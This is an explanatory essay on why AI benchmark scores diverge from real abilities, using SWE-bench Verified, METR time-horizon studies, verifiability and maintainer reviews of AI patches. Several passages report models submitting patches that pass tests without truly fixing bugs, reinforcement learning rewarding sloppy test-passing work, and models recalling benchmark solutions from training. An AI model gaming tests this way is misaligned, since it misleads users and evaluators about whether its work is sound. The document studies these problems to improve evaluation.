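# Why AI benchmark scores diverge from the abilities they stand for, and whether labs train on benchmarks

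## How a benchmark score is made and what it stands for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule that yields a comparable score for each model. Developers publish benchmark scores when they announce new models, customers use them to compare products, and researchers use them to track progress in the field. Most of these readers want to know whether a model can write useful software, give sound medical help or do research, and care little about the tasks themselves. They accept the score as evidence because those abilities are slow and expensive to measure directly. The strength of that evidence depends on how the score is produced. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified illustrates the process well.

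### From a bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original set, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular open-source Python projects. (A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which the project's maintainers may accept, or "merge".) The researchers selected merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a second filter. The company hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task, and discarded a task if any of the three raised a serious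 objection. It drew the final 500 from the remaining tasks.

One of the 500 began as a bug report about Django, a framework for building websites. Django checks each new username against a pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the dollar sign in a Python pattern also matches just before a final newline, so Django would accept a username that ends with one. Grosse suggested replacing the markers at both ends of the pattern. A contributor working on the fix found that the start marker already worked correctly, and the version Django merged replaces only the `$` with `\Z`, in two places.

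The benchmark resets the repository to the commit (the saved state of the code) just before that fix. The model receives this old code and the text of the issue, but not the human fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests. It works through a harness, the software around a model during a test, including its tools, prompts and memory. The harness lets the model search and edit the files and run code. The model then submits a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, which for the username bug needs to change only two lines.

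The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in. A test that submits a name with a newline on the end and expects Django to refuse it would behave this way. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the human fix, and they are there to catch damage to everything else; in the original SWE-bench the median task has 51 of them. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that fixes half the problem, a patch that breaks something nearby and no patch at all count the same, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes. The score is then simply

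score = 100 × (tasks on which every test passed) ÷ (tasks attempted)

and with 500 tasks each one is worth 0.2 of a percentage point.

That percentage measures a model together with a harness. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness, and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 23% to 33.2% when one publicly available harness replaced another. Using their own tooling, they measured 33% for a DeepSeek model for which DeepSeek reported 57.6%. The number of tasks also varies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for the 484 tasks that run reliably on its machines.

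### From the percentage to the claim

Suppose a model resolves 80% of the tasks, about where the best systems stood in early 2026. To get from there to "this model can do software engineering", a reader has to accept several things that the score does not establish:

- a patch that passes the tests has fixed the bug, and a patch that fails them has not;
- the model got there by working the problem out, and did not recall the answer;
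- the 500 tasks are a fair sample of bug fixes;
- whoever can fix bugs like these can also do the rest of an engineer's job;
- the model will do as well with the tools, code and instructions of an actual user.

Jimenez and colleagues themselves warned that passing tests is not enough, since model-written code was often less complete, less efficient or harder to read than what people write. The sample is also lopsided. By Brand and Denain's count, Django alone supplies nearly half of the tasks, five projects supply over 80%, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The largest leap is from fixing bugs to doing the whole job. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). OpenAI's annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than an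 hour for about 90% of the tasks, and more than four hours for only three of them.

Much of this follows from how the set was built. Merged changes that come with their own tests tend to be small and self-contained, and reviewers who remove vague issues also remove much of engineers' everyday work. Brand and Denain therefore interpret the benchmark more narrowly, saying that a very high score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. That is useful to know, but software engineering involves much more than fixing such issues.

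The target is the real ability or outcome that people take the score to indicate, in this case software engineering. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the target, in this case the percentage of tasks resolved. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure, so it depends on whether the steps in the list above hold. The idea comes from psychology, where testers needed a way to judge measures of things like personality that nobody can observe directly.

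Even people who build benchmarks disagree about how much a score shows beyond the benchmark itself. In a podcast by Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that, short of cheating, a model that does well on a benchmark will do well on similar tasks, and that people had no basis for expecting more. His colleague Tom Adamczewski replied that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar, and that his own record was poor. If he had heard in 2020 that AI would answer the expert-written science questions in the benchmark GPQA, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than the world saw when models were getting about half of them right. He suspects that long, messy real-world work is hard to capture in any benchmark, and that better design will only partly help. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Burnham's rule is correct but gives little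 guidance about tasks outside the benchmark, which are what most people who read scores want to know about.

### How carefully benchmark papers make the connection

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check on the practice. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, nearly all from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the papers that plainly did not introduce a benchmark of model abilities, which left 522. Then 29 experts read these, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each, covering what the paper set out to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them, and what it claimed based on the scores.

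Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many competing definitions or no clear one. In 12.3% of the papers, the tasks came entirely from convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is readily available, and another 27.0% used it in part. The review uses AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, to show how this can mislead. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them would not predict how well a model handles harder arithmetic. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

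These figures describe how papers defend their benchmarks, not how well the benchmarks predict anything. A test with a fuzzy definition may still track a useful ability, and careful argument doesn't guarantee that a test will. The reviewers' classification of the papers was also somewhat rough. When second reviewers went over 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A survey of conference papers also misses benchmarks that companies release on their own websites, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. The review does show that close to half of the papers made no case for the link between the score and the ability it stands for, which leaves readers to take that link on trust.

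### Scores in units of human time

A percentage also depends on how hard the tasks happen to be, so 80% on one benchmark and 80% on another may have nothing in common. One response is to express performance in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, made the measure popular. People with the relevant skills do the tasks against the clock, the model attempts the same tasks, and a curve relates its chance of success to the time *t* that the people needed:

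chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* = *h*. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a human, and the model may finish them in minutes.

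A time horizon is easier to grasp than a percentage, but it depends on trustworthy human times. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix six of the SWE-bench Verified issues. Annotators had estimated that four of these would take under 15 minutes each, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six issues are too few to settle much, but they suggest that estimated durations can be off by a factor of five. A time horizon is also a score on particular tasks with a particular grader, so every step from proxy to target still needs an argument.

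### Targets that no benchmark reaches

Jimenez and colleagues say that a good benchmark needs tasks that are hard for models but easy to check. Some abilities people care about are not easy to check. A target is non-benchmarkable if it has no grading rule that is easy to apply, repeatable and agreed upon.

Judgement in code design is hard to score with unit tests. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that supply them with training tasks, quote a researcher who said that many solutions pass the tests but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. It takes years to find out whether a design was good, as other people try to extend the code, and experienced engineers will disagree about it in the meantime. SWE-bench gives the same mark to every patch that passes its tests. Yet many of its gold patches (the reference solutions) also tidy up the surrounding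 code and head off future problems, while the early models that Jimenez and colleagues tested fixed only the reported fault.

The choice of a research question is even harder to grade. Once someone has picked a question, a program can sometimes check the answer, as it does for Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems. That collection has to leave out problems whose solutions a program could not verify. But to grade the choice itself, a grader would have to know what the research found, whether it mattered, and what the same people would have found if they had worked on something else, of which there is no record.

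Evidence about the quality of advice has the same gap. Suppose a model tells someone to change careers or put off an operation. The result appears years later, mixed with the effects of everything else in that person's life, and nobody can observe what would have happened with the opposite advice. A grader can check the facts in the reply or ask a panel how sensible it sounds, but both are proxies for the outcome, and advice that sounds sensible can turn out badly.

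With money and patience, a benchmark can use expert graders to score some work that no test suite could handle. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, two human judges score each essay-length proof using detailed marking rules, and this procedure has worked on AI entries too. Expert grading helps much less when the results of the work take ten years to appear.

### The same parts, used for training

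Graded tasks are also used to train models, through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make what the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely and what it did in low-scoring attempts less likely. The grader has to be able to recognise a correct solution, but nobody has to supply one. Common versions of the method compare attempts at the same task with each other, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Because the algorithm has no access to what the grader's designer intended, it reinforces sloppy work if that work passes the tests.

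An RL environment is a set of tasks, tools and a grader whose scores are used to update a model through reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain's first example is a code repository at a fixed commit with failing tests, an operating system and tools for the model to work with, and a grader that runs the tests and checks that they pass. A SWE-bench Verified task has the same parts, a comparison Barber and Denain also make. The difference is that a benchmark score is reported in a table of results rather than used to update the model's weights.

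Connecting a benchmark's grader to a training algorithm turns the benchmark into an environment, and an environment can serve as a benchmark by reporting the average score of a model with fixed weights on its tasks. Builders of such tasks treat the two as one product. The full title of *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes an automated factory for both training data and evaluation benchmarks, and the system turned 269 of 671 GitHub issues into working tasks at an average cost of 4.5 US cents each. Jimenez and colleagues had earlier done something similar by publishing SWE-bench together with 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects. They chose to keep the two sets of projects separate so that models trained on the examples would not see the test projects, but the task format does not enforce this separation.

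### Two questions

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people make it a goal. People discussing AI benchmarks often cite it immediately, and so conflate two questions that need different evidence: whether scores would diverge from the abilities they stand for even if nobody trained for the test, and what training for the test adds to that divergence.

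The recent history of SWE-bench Verified contains an answer to each. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some of the tests reject correct fixes, which lowers the score even of a model that has never seen the benchmark. The second is that models had been exposed to the benchmark. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of at least some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the patch for the Django username task, including the new pattern, when given only the task's identification number.

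The two effects can reinforce each other. OpenAI found that models which had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because they knew details that badly written tests required but the issue never mentioned. The two effects still need separate remedies. If the benchmark used new issues from the same 12 projects, kept secret until the day of the test, Gemini's memory of the username bug would not help it. But the new issues would still mostly be short bug fixes with clear descriptions, and unit tests would still determine which patches count.

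## Why tasks that can be graded automatically are the ones models learn best

Benchmark builders and developers choosing tasks for reinforcement learning both look for tasks that can be graded cheaply and reliably. A benchmark therefore tends to test the kind of work that models learn fastest, and its scores can overstate their wider abilities even if no developer has ever looked at the benchmark.

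### What makes a task easy to train on

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) begins by observing that checking a solution can take much less or much more effort than producing one. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. The sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to work out. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

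Work done in advance can make checking easier. With an answer key, marking a competition maths problem means comparing two numbers, and a thorough set of tests saves a reviewer from reading code line by line. SWE-bench, for example, pairs each issue with tests from the human fix.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

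- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a grader can check a solution within seconds;
- it can check many solutions at the same time;
- its verdicts follow the quality of the solution closely, with little noise;
- it can rank several solutions to one problem by how good they are.

According to Wei, nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition except the last, and a benchmark that failed the others would be unlikely to become popular. Most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, but averaging over many answers gives a graded score.

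The speed and scale of grading matter because reinforcement learning takes many attempts at each task. A rough estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, put the computing cost of training on one hard programming task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. One reader thought this too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. Running a test suite usually adds little to that cost. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spent an hour judging each attempt, grading alone would cost $10,000 to $100,000 per task. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train on far more tasks when a program can grade them.

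"Law" is a strong word for this relationship. Wei's historical evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But hard-to-verify tasks rarely become benchmarks, so nobody has a comparable record of how models progressed on those. He also gives no units for testing whether the relationship is proportional. The selection effect depends only on the weaker claim that models are easier to train on tasks that are easy to grade accurately, which follows from how reinforcement learning works.

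Automatic grading doesn't guarantee a capable model, either. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. METR applied the same method in each domain, so it could score the visual tasks, but models still did badly on them.

### Checks that a model runs for itself

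Automatic checks also help after training, while the model is working. Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, describes a routine in which the model writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats. If it misreads something or makes a bad choice, a test will often expose the mistake while the model can still fix it. For the Django username bug, a model can write a test for the stray newline and edit the pattern until the test passes. The same routine works on much larger projects if good tests are fairly easy to write and take few resources to run, and if the work can progress through small fixes.

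Greenblatt sorts tasks into three kinds: those a model can easily check itself, those only its trainers can easily check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. The page *rethinking verifiability* illustrates the first two kinds with a coding problem that comes with tests the model can run and a competition maths problem whose answer key only the trainer holds. Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. If he is right, a model's ability to test its own work explains more of the difference in performance than the trainer's ability to grade it.

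His figures are one researcher's judgement, based on the models of early 2026. He estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's task suite. He had expected a factor of about four, and considers a factor well above 100 plausible. He also estimates that the horizon is two to three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's suite. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on those easily checked software tasks than on the companies' internal work.

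Some of this is based on trials that outsiders cannot repeat, because Greenblatt does not say which projects he used. Two were software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of it reusable, and occasionally nudged the models when they stopped early or chose poor priorities. He estimates that the models completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the resulting programs came close to a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. The models did less well on an AI research task where people had already found most of the improvements. They made between a few days' and slightly over a week's progress, and spent much of their effort on small adjustments because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

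Greenblatt estimated the 50% horizon on these favourable tasks at between a month and several years, but put the 90% horizon far lower. Most of that gap comes from differences between tasks. A model may complete one very large project and fail on another that looks equally routine, because part of the second requires judgement.

The choice of tasks in METR's suite also contributes to the factor of 20. Greenblatt thinks better harnesses would raise scores on the suite somewhat, but he attributes most of the difference to the tasks themselves, partly because those still unsolved are not typical software jobs. METR acknowledges that it mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. Choosing tasks this way makes models look weaker than they are on ordinary work of the same type, while choosing tasks that can be graded automatically makes them look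 stronger. Both biases occur in the same benchmark, and their net effect can depend on which ability the benchmark is used to estimate.

### Work that divides into small pieces

A reader of Greenblatt's post offered a different explanation for the long horizons. The reader imagined an unlimited supply of people working on a project, each of whom had to leave after a fixed number of hours, and proposed measuring the project's length by the shortest shift that would still get it done. By that measure, many easily checked projects are much shorter than they look.

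Rebuilding an existing program is easy to divide among people when its tests and a working original are available. A newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, write the missing piece and run all the tests to check that nothing else broke. The next newcomer needs to know almost nothing about the previous one's work. The reader thought that people working in shifts of a few days could finish the kind of project Greenblatt described, but would make many mistakes in parts the tests didn't cover and leave behind code that was hard to maintain. Models seemed to fail in roughly the same way. Searching for security flaws is also easy to divide, since people can look in different places and then concentrate on the best leads.

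On this account, the models' true horizon might be a few days or a week, rather than the months or a year that Greenblatt's measure gives. The reader agreed that training on checkable tasks helps, but thought that models succeed at the longest projects mainly because those projects are easy to divide into smaller tasks.

The post's author broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be a few days on this definition. He replied that he had assumed computing budgets between 1% and 100% of the cost of human labour, not unlimited computing. He also argued that a one-week horizon would matter much more on the new measure than on the old one, because many one-week shifts can add up to a very large project. He expected models to become unusually good at leaving notes for one another and picking up a project from written records, which would make human shifts a poor guide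 to what models can do.

The two explanations differ less on what models can do now than on what further training will achieve. If training on graded tasks is the main cause of the models' strengths, developers can extend those strengths by building graders for new kinds of work. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies already building RL environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If the main cause is that these tasks are easy to divide into parts, a grader will help less with work that has to be considered as a whole, such as designing a system whose parts all depend on one another.

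The two explanations are hard to separate because the tests that grade a task often also divide it into pieces. From a list of failing tests, each newcomer can see what to do next and when that piece is finished. Greenblatt's large projects had both advantages, so they don't show which one matters more. To find out, researchers would need tasks that a program can grade but that don't split, along with tasks that split easily but that a program can't readily grade.

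### Looking for the effect in the data

The longest-running evidence comes from METR's own tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rated them for "messiness", meaning features of real work that benchmarks usually leave out. Each task got one point for each of 16 properties it had. For example, a task got a point if it gave the model no way to check its answer, if a mistake was likely to do permanent damage, or if the surroundings changed while the model worked.

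The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the software tasks in the suite, each extra point was associated with a drop of about 8.1 percentage points in success rate, relative to what the task's length would predict. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length did not. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the model to work out a hidden function while limiting its probes, so it could not keep guessing and checking.

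The models in that analysis date from 2025 and earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but the trend is more informative. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half. The models did worse on messier tasks, but messiness didn't visibly slow their progress.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, reads the same ratings less favourably. He points to a chart on which no model exceeded 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result, since METR itself says those tasks are closer to real work. The 30% ceiling cannot hold for the short tasks in that half, because success on them rose by more than 30 points. It could still hold for the messier half overall, because messier tasks also tend to take longer, and models of that period were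 weak on long tasks. Witkin's criticism of the whole suite is stronger. He quotes METR's statement that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. Comparing tasks within the suite can show what happens as they become somewhat messier, but the suite includes nothing like the research paper.

The ratings have another weakness. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose properties they expected to trouble the models of the day, which makes a negative relationship between messiness and model success more likely. One of their own experiments also showed that making a task messier for people can make it easier for a model. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents, and they made it messier by scrambling the file names and describing the source more vaguely. Human workers then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate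 of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly that phrase, found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

In 2026 another researcher tried to identify the cause with newer models. The researcher had GPT-5.4 inspect each of METR's longer tasks from inside the test environment and rate it on about 25 properties, including whether a model could easily check its progress, whether the task resembled common training material and whether it required new ideas. The researcher then compared these ratings with how much better or worse two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models did on each task than its length would predict.

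The result was close to null. The researcher had named three properties in advance as the most promising, including a version of Greenblatt's category that wasn't restricted to software. Their effects were small and highly uncertain, and one was in the opposite direction from what was expected. Only one of the other properties named in advance, whether a model could solve the task by combining methods it already knew, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

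This is evidence against any simple formula for which tasks are easy for models. It is weaker evidence against the selection effect, because every task in the suite came from a narrow range of automatically gradable work, mostly in software, machine learning and security. We can therefore learn little from it about tasks that are harder to grade. The researcher also raised this problem, along with possible errors in GPT-5.4's ratings and in the human times, but still believed that models were much stronger on some kinds of task than on others.

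A third piece of evidence, also from 2026, is a test of progress on work that seems hard to check. Twelve models, released over about three years, each had three attempts to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs argue over which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge. The test listed 14 requirements for a correct version.

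The models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded only as right or wrong, so the ability seemed to appear all at once. The author concludes that people who try each new model on difficult research and find the output unusable may be missing steady improvement. The early attempts were also so poor that a grader would have found little difference between them, which made the task look less suitable for training than it turned out to be.

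One task and 36 attempts are too few to establish a general pattern, and the later models may have learned about the experiment from published material. The task was also easier to check than it first appeared, as the list of 14 requirements shows, and it did not include choosing which experiment to run, where Greenblatt found models weak. Still, the study shows that more work can become checkable once someone puts effort into a grader. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that much more will, with language models certifying that a document's facts are accurate, its logic consistent and its central idea novel. Whether such certificates would make good training signals depends on Wei's condition about noise, since a model's verdict on novelty may be only loosely related to actual novelty.

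### Two jobs of equal value

A company that sells tax software might have two jobs, each worth $50,000 to the company, that would each take a skilled engineer 200 hours. One is to rewrite the tax calculator in a faster programming language, and the company has 10,000 past calculations to compare the new version against. The other is to redesign the whole program so that other teams can add new countries over the next five years. The company will find out whether the redesign was good as those teams try to use it.

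A benchmark builder can turn the rewrite into an automatically graded task by holding back some of the past calculations, running the new program on them, and comparing its answers with the original ones. The builder collects 500 such rewrites from different companies and leaves out the redesigns, since no program can score them.

Now suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours on METR's suite. Greenblatt's factor of 20 gives it a horizon of 200 hours on the rewrites. For the redesign, divide the 10 hours by 2.5, the middle of his range for internal company work, which gives 4 hours. That may well be generous, because the redesign is harder to check than much of that work. With the time-horizon formula and β set to 1, the chances of success are:

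rewrite: 1 ÷ (1 + 200/200) = 50%

redesign: 1 ÷ (1 + 200/4) ≈ 2%

The benchmark score of 50% is accurate for rewrites. Nobody cheated, and the benchmark has no faulty tests, but it contains no redesigns. A manager who took the score as the model's chance of success on any 200-hour software job would therefore overestimate its chance on the redesign by a factor of about 25.

Then a new model comes out with twice the horizon on rewrites, and the benchmark score rises to 67%. With that same score, the chance of success on redesigns could be about 4%, if the horizon there has doubled as well, or still 2%, if the developer's new training helped only with work that has tests.

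METR's finding that cleaner and messier tasks improved in parallel favours the first possibility, though its tasks were far tidier than the redesign. A more direct test would be to have experienced engineers judge both models' designs, ideally after other people had tried to build on them. Even a few such trials would show roughly how progress on the benchmark relates to progress on design work, and the company could then use the benchmark to track that work for as long as the relationship held. Greenblatt gives a reason to expect the relationship to change. He thinks each doubling of the time horizon on easily checked tasks is now coming more easily than the last, because a model that keeps catching its own mistakes can keep working, while taste and judgement are improving much more slowly.

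## What automatic graders miss and what they wrongly reject

A benchmark that contains only code rewrites can mislead people about how well a model handles redesigns. If its grader makes mistakes, it can also mislead them about how well the model handles rewrites. Researchers study these mistakes by grading the same answers to the same tasks with different graders.

A false pass is a bad answer that the grader accepts, and a false failure is a good answer that it rejects. Which answers count as good depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose a patch fixes a bug but leaves the code too tangled for any maintainer to merge. The grader is right to pass it if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can write a working fix, but not if it is meant to measure whether a model can write code that a project can use.

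### Maintainers in place of unit tests

In March 2026 METR asked four software maintainers whether they would merge patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

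METR tried to make the reviews as much like ordinary ones as possible. It uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written it, though some may have guessed from the style. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes and said why. Unlike in ordinary reviews, they could not run the project's automatic checks, but METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because it had not properly prompted the models to write any. This made the reviews more lenient towards the models than real ones would be.

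In its main analysis, METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's own tests as rejected, so before any adjustment the maintainers could lower a model's score but not raise it.

Maintainers also turn down good work sometimes. To find out how often, METR included 47 of the human-written gold patches. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then used this figure as a baseline:

adjusted score = share of the model's patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

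A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore scores 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. The benchmark's tests accept every gold patch, so the same adjustment divides the automatic score by 100% and leaves it unchanged.

After this adjustment, the automatic scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

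The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, even though the projects had already merged them. Many of their objections must have concerned finishing touches, because they rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to something they would merge. METR repeated the comparison with a looser standard, counting any patch rated above 80% as a success. The models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

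The adjustment is approximate. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept bad patches. It also depends on a sample of only 47. Given sampling error alone, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its results. With METR's averages, a baseline of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. There is little doubt that the gap exists, though its size is uncertain.

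The gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either a stricter project or a stricter reviewer.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers could give three main reasons for requesting changes: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor (for example, wordy or inconsistent with the project's conventions). Unit tests are supposed to catch the first two problems but rarely check for the third.

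The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also judged that more of its patches passed the tests without solving the problem. The acceptance rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many tasks that the older model had failed, but maintainers objected to the quality of its code on those tasks. This kind of rise in the benchmark score is real progress towards working code, but it gives the project few extra patches it can merge unchanged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

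METR's *Research Update* describes a smaller trial from August 2025 with a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human developers' tests. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one got the core function wrong. The reviewers estimated a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four usable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on an average task. Across all 15 patches, the estimated average was 42 minutes each. METR describes these estimates as very rough, but they suggest that a patch can be unfit to merge and still save someone time.

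The 2025 trial gave a harsher result partly because the reviewers counted missing tests and documentation against the model and the changes were larger. The human versions averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than much other software. The later study was a better test of the grader because it used actual maintainers, a human baseline and more models.

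### How far the result reaches

METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. The models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their scores from the tests. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was reversed. With only five models, the evidence for a growing gap could hardly be strong, and METR treats it as weak.

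The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* looks only at the merge rates and questions whether METR's rising line describes them best. Converting the results into time horizons makes the doubt easier to understand. In order of release, the five models had 50% horizons of 4, 31, 35, 39 and 50 minutes according to the tests, and 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The maintainers' figures vary too much to establish either growth or stagnation. METR trusts only the difference in level between the two sets of horizons, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and some of these values come from extending the curve beyond the data.

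These results may also understate what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and received no comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of producing mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality complaints. The study covers only one benchmark and one harness. Its models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

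Maintainers on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, merge a larger share of AI-written code than in METR's study. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. Projects merged 71.5% of them overall and 64% of those for bug fixes. The two results are compatible because the conditions were different. People on GitHub choose which jobs to give an agent, can ask it to try again, and may never submit its worst attempts. The benchmark gives every model the same tasks and uses its first attempt. METR's result is about what a benchmark pass is worth under those conditions, which is a narrower question than how useful the models are to people who work with them.

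### Wrong fixes that pass

Maintainers' complaints about style don't show how often a passing patch doesn't work. SWE-bench's builders checked their tests against only the old code and the human fix, but a model might produce many other versions. Tests that give the right result on those two can still accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest*.

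Estimates of how often automatic graders pass wrong patches vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches from an early GPT-4-based system, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed, and a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which found that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to write new tests for code that the original tests did not reach. They then had it produce deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and wrote further tests to catch those. This strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed. The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

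Their main example is another Django task, which is to change how Django passes a database password to another program so that it uses an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the human fix converts the password to a string first. The original test used a password that was already a string, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it. The new test uses a password of another type, such as an integer, and those patches fail.

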